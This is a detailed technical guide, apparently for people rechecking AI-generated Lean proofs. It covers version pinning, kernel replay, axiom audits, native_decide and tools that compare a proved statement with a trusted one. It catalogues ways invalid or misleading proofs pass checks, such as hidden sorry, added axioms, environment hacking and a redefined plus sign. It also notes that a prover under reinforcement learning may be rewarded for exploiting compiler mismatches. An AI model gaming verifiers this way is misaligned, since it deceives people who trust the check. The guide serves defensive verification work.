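The file `lean-toolchain` usually has one line, such as `leanprover/lean4:v4.9.0`. The program elan reads it and runs that release of Lean, so a rechecker can keep many versions on one computer. The lakefile, used by Lean's build tool Lake, lists the libraries the project needs. It may specify a particular Mathlib release or just the latest state of a branch. The file `lake-manifest.json` records the exact commit Lake chose for each library, including Mathlib's own dependencies.

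The manifest is the most valuable of the three. If the lakefile specifies the latest Mathlib, only the manifest records which version the author used. Running `lake update` can overwrite the manifest, so a rechecker should build the project as it arrived, without running that command.

Mathlib is large and slow to compile. Ilin timed a full build at 37 minutes on a machine with 16 processors, or more than nine hours of total processor time. Most people run `lake exe cache get`, which downloads olean files that Mathlib's servers have already compiled. These files must match the project exactly, and having the same version of Lean is not enough. *Lean Eval*, a benchmark from Lean's developers, gives the example of a library that uses the same Lean version as the benchmark, 4.35.0, but a different Mathlib commit, so importing the library's compiled files fails. Leftover files from an earlier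 build can cause similar problems, so it is best to delete them when changing versions.

Using the cache also means trusting the downloaded files, which Lean does not recheck. That is acceptable for a batch of competition proofs, but an important theorem justifies the nine hours of processor time needed to compile Mathlib from source.

### Recovering a version that nobody stated

Many releases lack some of this information, and a paper may give only a Lean version. For example, *Record compositions of alternating permutations and noncommutative symmetric functions* (2026), which presents results from the AI system AxiomProver, specifies Lean 4.31.0 and does not guarantee that its files work with any other version. Mathlib tags a commit for each Lean release, so the tag v4.31.0 is the natural starting point here.

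If the paper names no version, the rechecker can look next in the repository's history. The current version files may be newer than the proofs, so the rechecker should read those files as they stood in the commit that added the proofs. Wieser told people to find AlphaProof's version this way. Each Mathlib commit contains its own `lean-toolchain` file, so anyone who knows the Mathlib commit can find the matching Lean version.

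Other people's checking tools can also help identify the versions a proof needs. SafeVerify has separate copies for Lean 4.14.0, to check Seed-Prover's published solutions, and for Lean 4.15.0, to check Kimina-Prover's. The proofs also contain clues. A file that uses `Complex.abs` or the old sum notation probably predates the change to that notation.

As a last resort, one can search Mathlib's history for the commit that breaks the proof. The Lean community dashboard does this for projects with a program called hopscotch, which finds the last commit on which a project builds and the first on which it breaks. The same approach works for a standalone proof file. The Fermat project was 2,064 commits behind when the dashboard tested it, and a binary search would find the break in about 11 builds. The search needs one version on which the file compiles. If the file's date is known, finding one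 usually means trying a few Mathlib releases from the preceding year.

A version found this way may not be the one the laboratory used. This hardly matters if the proof passes every part of the recheck, since the theorem then has a valid proof in that version. If the proof fails, the rechecker learns very little, because a difference between the two versions could be the cause.

The benchmark has versions too. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) lists five widely used variants of miniF2F and notes that papers often don't specify which one they used. Two variants may state the same problem differently, so knowing the right Lean and Mathlib versions is not enough to identify the statement the model had to prove.

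### Keeping the old version or porting the proof

A rechecker who knows the original Lean and Mathlib versions can rebuild the proof on them or port it to current versions by editing it until it compiles.

Using the original versions keeps the files exactly as the laboratory released them, whereas porting changes the proof. When Ilin's agents moved their archive to Lean 4.34.0, they edited 639 files, and some of the repairs weakened supporting results by strengthening their hypotheses, for instance by adding measurability assumptions. Ilin states that the successful build does not show that every declaration is equivalent to its earlier form. Martens and colleagues also worry that heavily automated repair could alter a proof's reasoning beyond recognition.

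A port may also change the theorem. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe an exercise about perfect sets from the ProofNet benchmark. The original version spelled out what "perfect" means because Mathlib had no definition, and a later version uses Mathlib's `Perfect`. A mathematician would treat the two as interchangeable, but in Lean somebody has to prove that they are equivalent. A statement's meaning can change even if nobody edits it, because it depends on Mathlib's definitions. Every port therefore needs a new statement comparison.

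Porting a proof to newer versions of Lean and Mathlib can avoid bugs that remain in the old ones. Lean 4.9.0 still has the bug that let the one invalid proof in DeepSeek's miniF2F archive compile without an error. Mathlib's definitions can also be wrong, and *Moonshine Conjecture Formalized* (2026) points out that projects that stay on an old release do not automatically get the corrections made in a new one. Porting also lets the rechecker use current checking tools.

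But newer versions can have bugs of their own. While investigating DeepSeek's proofs, Deming Xu ran a small test file containing `sorry` on two versions of Lean. Version 4.18.0 correctly listed `sorryAx` among the axioms, but a release candidate of 4.19.0 listed no axioms.

Porting has become much easier. In the move to Lean 4.34.0, the first round of repair jobs succeeded for 95 of the 97 broken projects in Ilin's archive, although the combined library needed further work before it built. In the discussion that Tao started in May 2025, Oliver Nash had been certain that AI could automate the repairs, and he has turned out to be right. Michael Rothgang, a Mathlib contributor, had estimated that simple scripts could handle about 80% of the work, mainly renamed lemmas and imports, but doubted that language models would do well on the rest.

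A recheck should start with the original Lean and Mathlib versions, because the laboratory's claim is about the files it released. Porting those files to other versions is a good second test, especially if the port changes only the proofs and not the statements. A failed port is almost no evidence against the original.

Ilin's archive serves people who want to build on a theorem by updating all its projects together so that new work can import them. The Palomar Registry, another archive that Ilin describes, keeps each version it has checked and asks authors to resubmit updates, a policy that better preserves evidence.

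### DeepSeek's archive on two versions of Lean

DeepSeek's miniF2F archive, written for Lean 4.9.0, shows how large the difference can be. AI developers have a reason to stay on old versions like this one because, as Myers explains, a model learns the lemma names and tactics of the versions in its training data and may do worse on others. The choice of version can also affect which problems a benchmark score covers. In the forum thread that Jiang started, Li Xuanji noticed that DeepSeek had left out problems that were incompatible with Lean 4.9.

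RexWang tested the archive on Lean 4.9.0, the old version, and on Lean 4.19.0. On 4.9.0, 438 of the 439 proofs passed an axiom check. On 4.19.0, Lean rejected 73 files, about one in six. Since only one proof had failed on 4.9.0, at least 72 of the 73 rejections were caused by the version change, not by errors in the proofs.

Seven of the 73 needed only a higher `maxRecDepth`, which limits how deeply Lean may nest calculations. Most of the others failed because a theorem had a new name. RexWang also found changes in precedence, stack overflows, and failures of `norm_cast`, a tactic that handles conversions between number types. RexWang concluded that upgrading was not an effective way to check this archive. That seems right, since someone would have had to edit 66 files to learn what the old version already showed.

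One proof was hard to check even in the old version. The problem `mathd_numbertheory_221` is to prove that exactly 11 positive integers below 1,000 have exactly three divisors. DeepSeek's proof uses `rfl`, which makes Lean work out both sides of an equation and confirm that they agree, in this case through an enormous calculation by very slow methods. The check used all 16 GB of memory on one participant's laptop without finishing. RexWang completed it in a few minutes with about 17.8 GB. GasStationManager, whose first attempt had also failed, moved to a larger cloud machine, where the proof passed SafeVerify using only the standard axioms.

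Another proof, about sums of binomial coefficients, timed out when Xu built the archive because it reached Lean's maximum of 200,000 heartbeats. Heartbeats measure memory allocation rather than time, so a slow computer does not cause this error. DeepSeek's file contained the line `set_option maxHeartbeats 0`, which removes the limit, but Xu had disabled that line while browsing the files.

### Telling a setup failure from an invalid proof

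An invalid proof and a valid proof that runs out of memory can produce the same error. When Xu listed the axioms of all 439 theorems, Lean printed "unknown constant" for only two. One had the invalid proof. The other appears to have been the divisor problem, whose proof was valid and only needed more memory. Lean had no record of either theorem because it had rejected the first proof and never finished checking the second.

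The table lists common symptoms and what to do about them.

| Symptom | Usual cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown constant or identifier, naming a Mathlib lemma | The lemma has a new name or no longer exists | Use the original versions |
| Error at an import | Mathlib's maintainers moved the file | Use the original versions |
| Syntax error in an ordinary-looking line | New notation, or a clash between imports | Restore the original versions and imports |
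| Maximum heartbeats or recursion depth | A limit | Check that the file's option lines are intact, then raise the limit |
| Stack overflow, crash or no result | Too little memory | Use a larger machine |
| Failed tactic or unsolved goal on the original versions | Possibly an invalid proof | Inspect the proof at that line |
| Compilation finishes, but Lean does not know the theorem | Lean never accepted the theorem | Count it as unproved |

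Raising the limits is safe. They determine how long Lean keeps trying, and the kernel still has to accept the result, so a higher limit cannot make Lean accept an invalid proof. A failed tactic counts against the laboratory only if it fails with the original versions and options and enough memory. Before reporting a failure, it is sensible to compile another proof from the same archive that other people have already checked. If that fails too, the installation is probably at fault.

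### Checking tools for old versions

Tools that check compiled proofs must also match the Lean version, because the format of olean files changes between releases. Someone who rebuilds a proof on Lean 4.9.0 therefore can't run the latest checker on it. The usual solution is a backport, a copy of a newer tool adapted to an older version of Lean.

GasStationManager backported SafeVerify to Lean 4.9.0 within a week of DeepSeek's release and ran it on the whole archive overnight. There are also copies of SafeVerify for Seed-Prover's solutions to the 2025 olympiad, for Kimina-Prover, and for Lean 4.20.0. The Lean 4.20.0 copy was made for the AI system Trinity's result related to the ABC conjecture.

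A backport is modified software, so it needs some scrutiny too. Rob Lewis quickly adapted an autograder, a program for marking Lean coursework, to show that it caught the fault in DeepSeek's invalid proof. Kim Morrison, who posted the demonstration, warned against relying on the 4.9.0 version and recommended upgrading to 4.15.0. Auguste Poiroux was using a backport of the REPL, a program that passes code to Lean and returns its messages. When a warning failed to appear, Poiroux could not immediately rule out the backport as the cause.

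*Lean Eval* shows how a benchmark can avoid most of these problems. In 2026 it supports two versions, Lean 4.35.0 and the release candidate 4.36.0-rc2. A single file lists both and, for each, fixes a separate Mathlib commit and the version of every other library. When someone submits a proof, the service finds the nearest `lean-toolchain` file and uses the matching configuration. It records the Lean version and the exact benchmark commit with the result. These Lean releases include checking tools built for the same version, so nobody has to backport a checker.

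The benchmark's automatic tests require every problem statement to compile on both versions, but they do not check that it means the same thing on both. If a Mathlib definition changed between the versions, the same text could state slightly different problems and still compile on both.

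## Replaying a proof through the kernel and listing its axioms

A successful build produces olean files that contain the theorems. The only evidence for those theorems so far is that Lean accepted them during the build, while it was also running whatever code the author had put in the source. Two more commands give better evidence. Replay has the kernel check the stored declarations again, and the axiom audit lists the axioms a theorem depends on. Both are easy to run, but either can give a clean result for a theorem that has no valid proof.

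### Replay, step by step

For several years the official replay tool was a separate program called lean4checker. Suppose that `test`, the small theorem about p and q, is in the file `MyProof.lean`, which Lean users call the module `MyProof`. After the build, the command `lake exe lean4checker MyProof` does the following:

1. It reads the olean file, which contains the name, statement and proof term of each theorem. It ignores the source text.
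2. It loads the environment that the file's imports provide.
3. It gives the file's declarations to the kernel one at a time, each after the ones it depends on. For `test`, the kernel again works out the type of `fun p q hp hq => ⟨hp, hq, hp⟩` and compares it with the statement.
4. It reports an error if the kernel rejects anything.

Replay runs no tactics, so a leftover search command such as `exact?` doesn't slow it down. But the kernel must repeat any long calculation that the proof term requires. DeepSeek's proof about numbers with three divisors, which needed almost 18 GB of memory, will probably need a machine with a lot of memory again.

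Replay catches Limperg's trick of writing a bogus theorem directly into the environment, because the kernel then checks the proof term for the first time and rejects it. The original lean4checker instructions, which Lean's *Deprecated* still includes, call this "environment hacking" and recommend the tool for detecting it. Replay also guards against accidental errors. Lean's manual mentions bugs in how Lean tracks the kernel's state, for example when it processes several proofs in parallel.

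The function that replays proofs, `Environment.replay`, is part of Lean itself because other programs need it too. In the forum discussion *Lean.Replay*, Morrison (2024) named the REPL as one of them. Limperg added that Aesop, a proof-search tactic, uses replay to combine results from different branches of a search because this seems safer than copying them. SafeVerify also builds on this function.

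### Replaying the imports as well

The ordinary command doesn't recheck a file's imports. If Limperg's bogus theorem were in a library that `MyProof` imports, lean4checker would load it in step 2 without sending it to the kernel. The option `--fresh` instead starts from an empty environment and replays every declaration, imported or new. For a proof that begins with `import Mathlib`, that means replaying all of Mathlib and the parts of Lean's own library that Mathlib depends on. A fresh replay also runs on a single thread, so it can't use a machine's other processors and may take far longer.

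Since version 4.28.0, released in February 2026, every copy of Lean has included the tool under the name `leanchecker`. Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.28.0* (2026) lists this among the release's main changes. The commands are now:

```
lake env leanchecker MyProof
lake env leanchecker
lake env leanchecker --fresh MyProof
```

The first replays one module on top of its imports, the second checks the project's olean files, and the third replays everything that `MyProof` depends on. A proof written for an older Lean still needs the matching version of lean4checker.

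Running a fresh replay on each of 200 competition proofs would send the same library through the kernel 200 times. It is much faster to run `lake env leanchecker --fresh Mathlib` once and then use the ordinary command for each proof, as long as the library files don't change. For a single important theorem, a fresh replay is simpler and worth the wait.

A fresh replay also removes much of the need to trust olean files downloaded from Mathlib's servers, since the kernel checks every theorem in them. But the replay cannot show that the files match Mathlib's source. If a downloaded file defined prime numbers wrongly, the kernel would still accept valid proofs about that definition. The tool also assumes that olean files have a valid format, and according to Lean's manual, an attacker could craft one that breaks this assumption.

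The rechecker has to replay the module that contains the proof. Harmonic's main olympiad file did not import the solutions, so replaying only that file would not have checked them. Replay also uses Lean's own kernel, so a bug in it can let the same invalid proof through twice. For this reason, some rechecks add a separately written kernel.

### Reading the axiom list

An axiom has no proof to check, so during replay the kernel accepts any axiom whose statement type-checks, including `sorryAx`. The `#print axioms` command lists the axioms a theorem uses.

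The command examines every definition, lemma and axiom mentioned in the theorem's statement and proof. It then does the same for each of those until it finds nothing new. The list therefore includes an axiom even if only a lemma fifty steps down uses it.

The best place for the command is a separate file, here called `Audit.lean`:

```
import MyProof
#print axioms test
```

The rechecker runs `#print axioms` from a separate file with `lake env lean Audit.lean`, which leaves the released files unchanged. This also avoids a restriction in some earlier versions of Lean, where, according to the manual at the time, the command did not work inside files that used the new module system. With a separate file, Lean also reports an unknown constant if the compiled `MyProof` does not contain `test`.

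For `test`, Lean replies that the theorem does not depend on any axioms. Most proofs that use Mathlib need some. The law of excluded middle, which says that every proposition is either true or false, gives the longest list that still counts as clean:

```
theorem excluded_middle (P : Prop) : P ∨ ¬P := Classical.em P
#print axioms excluded_middle
-- 'excluded_middle' depends on axioms:
--   [propext, Classical.choice, Quot.sound]
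```

A proof can be clean without using all three standard axioms. *Examples of distinct “axiom sets”* (Colboubrani, 2025) collects theorems that use no axioms, `propext` alone, `Quot.sound` alone, and all three. An audit program should therefore accept any subset of the three, including the empty one.

An unfinished proof looks like this:

```
theorem unfinished : 10 < 3 := by sorry
theorem main_result : 10 < 3 ∨ 1 = 2 := Or.inl unfinished
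#print axioms main_result
-- 'main_result' depends on axioms: [sorryAx]
```

Lean prints its usual warning at `unfinished` but not at `main_result`, even though neither theorem is proved. If `sorryAx` appears among a theorem's axioms, the theorem is unproved.

An axiom that someone has added appears under its own name:

```
axiom all_small : ∀ n : Nat, n < 100
theorem thousand_small : 1000 < 100 := all_small 1000
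#print axioms thousand_small
-- 'thousand_small' depends on axioms: [all_small]
```

This axiom is false, but a new axiom is not always a sign of cheating. Rute pointed out that the combinatorics benchmark CombiBench uses axioms in some of its problems, and the paper on finite fields used them for published results that nobody had yet proved in Lean. The auditor has to read what the axiom states. The proof then establishes the theorem on the assumption that the axiom is true, and the recheck report should state that assumption.

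Authors can make the audit part of the build. Lean's `#guard_msgs` command compares a message with the text the author expects and gives an error if they differ. A project that wraps `#print axioms` in it will fail to build if a later change to a library makes the theorem depend on a new axiom.

### Proofs that run compiled code

Some theorems are mostly arithmetic. An example from Lean's manual, written here as a theorem, adds up the whole numbers from 0 to 1,000:

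```
theorem bigSum : (List.range 1001).sum = 500500 := by native_decide
```

For many statements, Lean has a procedure that calculates whether they are true. The tactic `decide` evaluates the procedure by unfolding definitions according to the rules of the logic, and the kernel checks the result. This is slow for large calculations. `native_decide` instead runs the procedure as an ordinary program, which can be much faster, and accepts the answer.

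Lean has recorded the use of `native_decide` in different ways over the years. Kyle Miller explained the older design in *Linter for native_decide*, a discussion that Rothgang (2025) started. In that design, the tactic defined a Boolean value that stood for the calculation, then wrote a lemma that used the axiom `Lean.ofReduceBool` to get from that value to the theorem. When the kernel checked the lemma, it used Lean's evaluator to run the calculation, and if the answer was "true", the lemma became the proof.

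An axiom list from that period shows `Lean.ofReduceBool` for a `native_decide` proof, often along with `Lean.trustCompiler`. `Lean.trustCompiler` could be missing because the command had a bug and did not look for axioms that other axioms mention. The Lean Language Reference records this in its note on the fix.

Breitner (2026) announced the current design in *Heads up*, and it arrived in Lean 4.29.0. The tactic now runs each calculation itself and, if the answer is "true", adds a separate axiom stating that result. The axiom for the sum is `bigSum._native.native_decide.ax_1`, and the command `#check` displays its statement. Lean 4.35.0 removed the old mechanism.

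An audit program that searches for `Lean.ofReduceBool` will therefore miss any use of compiled code in a proof built on a current version of Lean. Searching the source for `native_decide` is also unreliable, because `decide +native` does the same thing and `bv_decide`, a tactic for fixed-width binary numbers, also runs compiled code. A program that compares the proof's axiom list with the three standard axioms catches all of these cases on any version.

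Replay cannot confirm the calculation. Under the old design, lean4checker could not check such proofs because it had no access to the compiler. Under the new design, the kernel accepts the axiom, so a clean replay of `bigSum` shows only that the theorem follows if the program gave the right answer.

### Whether to accept `native_decide`

Accepting `native_decide` means trusting both the compiler and the faster code that Lean's library tells it to substitute for many definitions. The kernel uses the original definition, while the compiled program runs the replacement. For the most common kinds of replacement, Lean requires no proof that the two agree. If they disagree on even one input, `native_decide` can prove a false equation, from which anything follows. In the discussion that Rute started, Niels Voss put the number of replacements in the hundreds and thought it very unlikely that all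 were correct.

Voss was right to be doubtful. The release notes for Lean 4.28.0 describe a mismatch between an array function's compiled code and its logical definition, which was exploitable only through `native_decide`. In September 2026 the security company Trail of Bits reported another such mismatch in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*. It was present in all stable versions up to 4.33.1 and let through a short bogus proof of the theorem, with an extra compiler axiom as the only sign that something was wrong.

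There were already strong arguments against `native_decide` in 2025. Carneiro (2025), in *ofReduceBool and all that*, argued that `Lean.ofReduceBool` stood for trust in "an unbounded set of extensions to the compiler", since any file can add its own replacements. Carneiro considered the axiom useful to an auditor only when it was absent. Wieser (2025), in *Axioms used by csimp are not reported*, had found that a replacement could depend on a false axiom, which would not be listed for a theorem proved with `native_decide`. If `Lean.ofReduceBool` appears in an old axiom list, the list may therefore be incomplete.

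Henrik Böving defended `bv_decide`, arguing that it runs a fixed program and that only replacements in Lean's core library can affect it, so people can review them all. Its calculations can involve tables with hundreds of thousands of entries, far too many for the kernel. Carneiro accepted that some tasks are too big for the slower methods. The objection was that the axiom list looked the same whether a well-reviewed tactic or something else had called the compiler, and nobody could reliably tell afterwards which it was.

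Giving each calculation a separate axiom partly answers this objection, because the auditor can now see which results the proof takes from compiled code and may be able to confirm them another way. For example, the auditor can confirm that the numbers from 0 to 1,000 sum to 500,500 by working out 1,000 × 1,001 / 2. Few calculations are this easy to confirm.

The finite-field paper discloses that it relies on compiled code for large computations. But Mathlib does not allow `native_decide`, although its automatic tests did not yet enforce this rule in May 2025. By January 2026, a daily check compared Mathlib's axioms with a permitted list. Hanson (2026), in *Why does the daily Nanoda check allow `Lean.trustCompiler`?*, noticed that the list included that compiler axiom but not `Lean.ofReduceBool`, so the check would still have caught a `native_decide` proof.

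For AI proofs of competition problems, a strict policy makes more sense. During reinforcement learning, a prover may find a mismatch that no person has noticed and be rewarded for using it. Competition problems also seldom need a calculation too large for the kernel. The option `decide +kernel` runs the calculation in the kernel and adds no compiler axiom, though it can get stuck on some recursive definitions. Existing proofs that depend on the compiler are not necessarily wrong, so a recheck should count them separately, as with the eleven in Kimina-Prover's release, and let readers decide whether to include them.

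### When a clean result is wrong

Replay checks only the declarations present in the olean file, so it can't detect that one is missing. If the main theorem never entered the environment, the tool still reports success as long as the other declarations pass the kernel's checks. When people suggested that DeepSeek should have used lean4checker, Rute pointed out that it would have passed a file whose theorem was missing.

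The problem is harder to notice in a large project. In *Checks for correctness*, Rute (2025) asked whether anyone had confirmed that all of the Equational Theories Project's results reached lean4checker. The project had proved 10,657 implications between algebraic laws in Lean and disproved another 586,925. David Renshaw replied that it checked the axioms of every result carrying a particular tag. Andrés Goens added that a program outside the proofs derived further implications from these results, so the project was trusting that program as well. Nobody can look for half a million theorems by hand, so a recheck on this scale needs a list of expected names and a script that fails if one is absent.

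`#print axioms` has also given a wrong answer about a missing theorem. In the discussion of DeepSeek's proofs that Jiang started, Deming Xu tested a short file with a theorem `f` that stated False. Its proof ended in `sorry` and defined a helper function that worked in any of Lean's universes, the levels into which Lean sorts its types. A release candidate of Lean 4.19.0 printed an error about the universes, and the kernel never received a usable `f`. Yet `#print axioms f` printed that `f` did not depend on any axioms. When Xu used `f` in a second theorem, the kernel gave an error saying that the constant was unknown. The command probably began its search at a theorem with no stored proof and so found no axioms to list.

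Lean 4.18.0 gave the correct answer, `sorryAx`, and participants suspected that new parallel processing had caused the fault. In Wieser (2025), *Checking axioms with leanchecker*, Thomas Zhu warned GasStationManager that SafeVerify used the same function to collect axioms and would get an empty list for this example. As a further safeguard, SafeVerify also requires the target theorem to be present after replay.

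Patrick Massot said the fault was a bug in a convenience command and objected to calling it a soundness bug, a term Lean users reserve for the kernel. Rute answered that an external check would catch such a proof, but 99% of Lean users don't run one. Massot was right about the logic, since the kernel had not accepted anything false. But Rute's point matters more for a recheck, because a reader who sees a clean axiom list will reasonably take it as evidence of a proof.

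A build without warnings is also not enough to show that every proof is finished. In *sorry warning not shown when Elab.async is disabled*, Wieser (2025) gave a file with two unfinished theorems. With Elab.async disabled, Lean warned only about the first.

### The combined rule

A rechecker should count a theorem as proved only if the project builds without errors on the original versions, the compiled file contains the theorem under the expected name, the kernel accepts every declaration on replay, and the axiom list contains only allowed axioms. The table shows why all four conditions are needed.

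| Fault | Build | Theorem present? | Replay | Axiom list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `sorry` in a lemma that the theorem cites | Passes, usually with a warning | Yes | Passes | Shows `sorryAx` |
| False axiom added by the author | Passes | Yes | Passes | Shows the axiom |
| Bogus theorem written into the environment | Passes | Yes | Fails | Can look clean |
| Theorem that never entered the environment | May pass | No | Passes | Can look clean |
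| Wrong answer from compiled code | Passes | Yes | Cannot test the answer | Shows a compiler axiom |
| Plus sign that means multiplication | Passes | Yes | Passes | Looks clean |

If any condition fails on the original versions, the rechecker should first rule out a problem with the setup, such as too little memory. The rechecker should list theorems that depend on a disclosed axiom or on compiled code separately, and state the extra assumption next to each result.

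For proofs from an untrusted source, having a tool collect the axioms after replay is safer than relying on `#print axioms`. Voss noted that code in a Lean file can change how that command behaves, and importing a hostile library is enough to run such code. SafeVerify reads the axioms from the replayed environment and, in the same run, checks that the theorem is present.

The last row of the table is Rute's example with the redefined plus sign. It meets all four conditions, so the rechecker still has to compare the statement with a trusted one.

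## Checking that the theorem proved is the theorem that was set

Rute's two-line file, in which Lean accepts 1 + 0 = 0, contains a valid proof of a misleading statement. To catch a case like this, a rechecker needs a trusted copy of the statement and a way to compare the two versions that doesn't rely on how they look.

### Why identical text can state different theorems

Lean works out what a line means from everything before it, including the imports. The plus sign, for example, abbreviates a general operation called `HAdd.hAdd`. This takes a hidden argument, known as an instance, that specifies how to add objects of a given type. For natural numbers Lean normally fills in the instance `instAddNat`. Rute's first line declares another instance, `instNatAdd`, which multiplies, and Lean then uses that one. The line `theorem foo : 1 + 0 = 0` therefore produces different terms in different files,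 shown here in simplified form:

```
-- in an ordinary file
HAdd.hAdd (instHAdd instAddNat) 1 0 = 0
-- in Rute's file
HAdd.hAdd (instHAdd instNatAdd) 1 0 = 0
```

When Lean prints a theorem, it omits the instances that define operations such as addition and shows only the usual plus sign. As Rute noted, even the commands `#check` and `#print` display 1 + 0 = 0 when the theorem proved uses a different definition of addition. Earlier lines in the file can also change notation, the automatic conversions between number types, or the command `theorem` itself.

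In *Tool to verify a solution solves the actual problem?*, a forum discussion that Nehal Patel started in 2025, Eric Wieser pointed out that identical syntax can produce different terms in two files even when nobody is cheating. Lean stores helper declarations it has already made, and their names depend on what else is in the file. Comparing the text of two statements can therefore miss a real difference, and comparing their terms can reveal differences that are harmless.

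### Comparing the compiled statements

The usual remedy starts with a trusted file containing the statement, any definitions it needs, and `sorry` in place of the proof. The rechecker compiles this file and the laboratory's file separately. A program then finds the theorem with the same name in both and compares the elaborated terms. In Rute's example, it would find `instAddNat` in one and `instNatAdd` in the other, and reject the proof.

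The program must also compare every definition that the statement uses. Suppose the trusted file contains this made-up example:

```
def TwinPrime (p : ℕ) : Prop := p.Prime ∧ (p + 2).Prime
theorem twins : ∀ n : ℕ, ∃ p, n < p ∧ TwinPrime p := sorry
```

The theorem is that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 2. Someone could submit a file that shortens the definition of `TwinPrime` to `p.Prime` and leaves the second line alone. The statement of `twins` would still be the same term, because it mentions `TwinPrime` only by name, but it would now mean only that there are infinitely many primes, which Euclid proved. The program therefore has to check the definition of `TwinPrime`, then the definitions it uses, and so on down.

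In the discussion that Rute started, Carneiro preferred giving the statement a name, such as `def RiemannHypothesis : Prop := ...`, and having the kernel check that the submitted theorem has that type. The trusted file would then contain no `sorry` theorem that a prover could cite as if it were proved. Carneiro also doubted that comparing two separate environments would work well in Lean. Rute objected that people don't usually set problems for students or AI models this way, and that it becomes awkward when the solver must supply a definition as well as a proof. Carneiro conceded that it wasn't great. The tools people use now compare two files instead.

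### The comparison tools

Rob Lewis's autograder was one of the first tools for this check. Reservoir, Lean's package index, describes it as working with Gradescope, a platform for marking coursework. In May 2025, Rute named it and SafeVerify as the two existing tools that did roughly what was needed, but neither had official support. The Lean FRO, the nonprofit that develops Lean, has since released Comparator. Axiom Math, the company behind AxiomProver, offers a comparison called `verify_proof` in its cloud service, AXLE. The table compares the three tools designed for more than coursework.

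| | SafeVerify | Comparator | AXLE's `verify_proof` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Two olean files | Two Lean source files and a configuration file | The text of the statement and proof, and a Lean version |
| How it compares | Name, kind and type of every declaration in the trusted file, plus the bodies of completed definitions | Exact match of the statement and everything it uses | Types may differ if Lean's rules reduce them to the same thing; also compares definitions |
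| Axioms allowed | The three standard axioms, unless the user edits the list | Those listed in the configuration file | The three standard axioms by default, with options to allow more |
| Isolation | None of its own; the user compiles the submission first | Builds and exports the submission in a sandbox | Its documentation recommends isolated tools for untrusted code |
| Still to trust | The imports, which it does not replay | The trusted file and its imports, the sandbox and the kernel | The Lean environment that the submitted code ran in |

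If a definition in the trusted file contains `sorry`, SafeVerify lets the submitter complete it in any way. According to *SafeVerify*, this also applies to any definition that uses the unfinished one, even if its own text is complete, so a submitter could rewrite a definition that the author meant to keep unchanged. Carneiro found a more serious gap in the handling of imports, since a submission can import a second file containing malicious code or unchecked declarations. Rute later suggested also running lean4checker over the whole project, which closes the gap if it checks all of the project's own files.

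AXLE's options can weaken its check considerably. According to Axiom Math's documentation page *verify_proof*, a user can name theorems that may contain `sorry`, and the tool then misses errors and forbidden axioms inside them. By default, it also replaces the submission's import lines with a standard set. Anyone who reports that a proof passed should therefore give the settings. AXLE also relies on an unchecked environment, and Axiom Math does not expect to change this because stricter tools already cover the cases where it matters.

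### Configuring and running Comparator

Comparator is the strictest of the three. It calls the trusted file the challenge and the submitted file the solution. To check the theorem `twins`, the configuration file would be:

```
{
  "challenge_module": "Challenge",
  "solution_module": "Solution",
  "theorem_names": ["twins"],
  "permitted_axioms": ["propext", "Quot.sound", "Classical.choice"],
  "enable_nanoda": false
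}
```

The first two entries name the files, the third lists the theorems to check, and the fourth lists the allowed axioms. The last entry can switch on a second kernel, nanoda. Comparator ignores theorems not on the list, so a typing error in the list could leave a theorem unchecked.

According to Reservoir's *Comparator*, the tool's official description, a successful run guarantees that each listed theorem proves the same statement as the challenge, uses no axioms beyond the permitted ones, and is accepted by Lean's kernel.

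Comparator builds the challenge in a sandbox that restricts where the process can write. A separate program, lean4export, then writes out the contents of the resulting olean file, also in a sandbox. Comparator repeats both steps for the solution. It reads only the exported data, because an olean file contains memory addresses that Lean follows without checking. An attacker could use them to take over the program that loads the file. Comparator then compares the statements and everything they use, checks the axioms, and replays the solution through the kernel.

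The guarantees assume that the user controls or trusts the challenge, everything it imports, and the project's lakefile. They also assume that the sandbox program, landrun, works properly and that the user does not run Comparator from a privileged account. Finally, they assume that the kernel is correct, or that at least one of the two kernels is correct if nanoda is on. This last assumption matters in practice because Comparator has failed to stop a kernel error.

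The user must also not have compiled the solution on the same machine beforehand, because the solution's code could have altered the challenge file. Boris Alexeev, who uses AI to formalize solutions to Erdős problems, found this off-putting because such files take a long time to finish and compiling them repeatedly is part of the work (*Does anyone use Comparator?*, Rute, 2025). Rute thought Comparator was still the best check available to someone in that position. An outside rechecker can easily meet this condition by copying both files to a fresh machine and letting Comparator do the first build.

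Henrik Böving, who wrote Comparator, deliberately gave it no fast mode. In *FRO's new verifier* (Rute, 2025), Böving reported that checking a recent Erdős proof took 20 seconds on one processor core. Kevin Buzzard, who had feared it would take an hour, thought this acceptable for a final check. Limperg wanted an option to trust Mathlib's compiled files, because expensive processors sit idle during AI training while Lean checks proofs. Böving replied that people would then no longer know what passing the official tool's check meant. Niels Voss asked that any faster version at least have a different name. I think Böving and Voss were right for rechecking, where a 20-second wait hardly matters.

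### When a tool rejects a valid proof

Exact comparison sometimes fails on harmless differences. Lean treats two terms as definitionally equal if its rules reduce them to the same thing, as with 2 + 1 and 3. Myers pointed out in the same discussion that changing imports can make Lean find an instance by a different route, giving terms that are definitionally equal but not identical. Comparator rejects such a pair, while AXLE accepts it by default. Myers thought exact comparison might be closer to the ideal for problems that require an answer in a fixed form, such as a numeral.

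Even definitional equality can be too strict. Thomas Zhu said in the thread about Comparator's users that the Seed-Prover team had used its own program instead of Comparator or SafeVerify. The program looked for errors, `sorry` warnings and extra axioms, and for final results it also tested whether the proved theorem was definitionally equal to the original. A few valid proofs failed because the team's standard header contained `open Classical`, which can change how Lean fills in a statement. The team inspected those cases by hand.

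A rejection may also have nothing to do with the statement. Patel ran Claude Opus 4.5 on 50 problems from each of six benchmarks. The model produced 139 proofs that compiled without `sorry`, of which 118 passed SafeVerify. Most of the 21 failures came from `native_decide`, so a rechecker needs to read the error message before reporting that a statement was altered.

If the statements really do differ, the rechecker can try to prove the trusted one from the laboratory's theorem. For the twin prime example, one line is enough:

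```
theorem restated : ∀ n : ℕ, ∃ p, n < p ∧ p.Prime ∧ (p + 2).Prime := twins
```

Lean accepts this if `TwinPrime` has its proper definition and rejects it if someone has removed the second half of that definition. The new theorem should then be checked with Comparator against its own trusted file, because importing the laboratory's code could also import altered notation. If the theorem passes, the difference was harmless.

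### Finding a trusted statement

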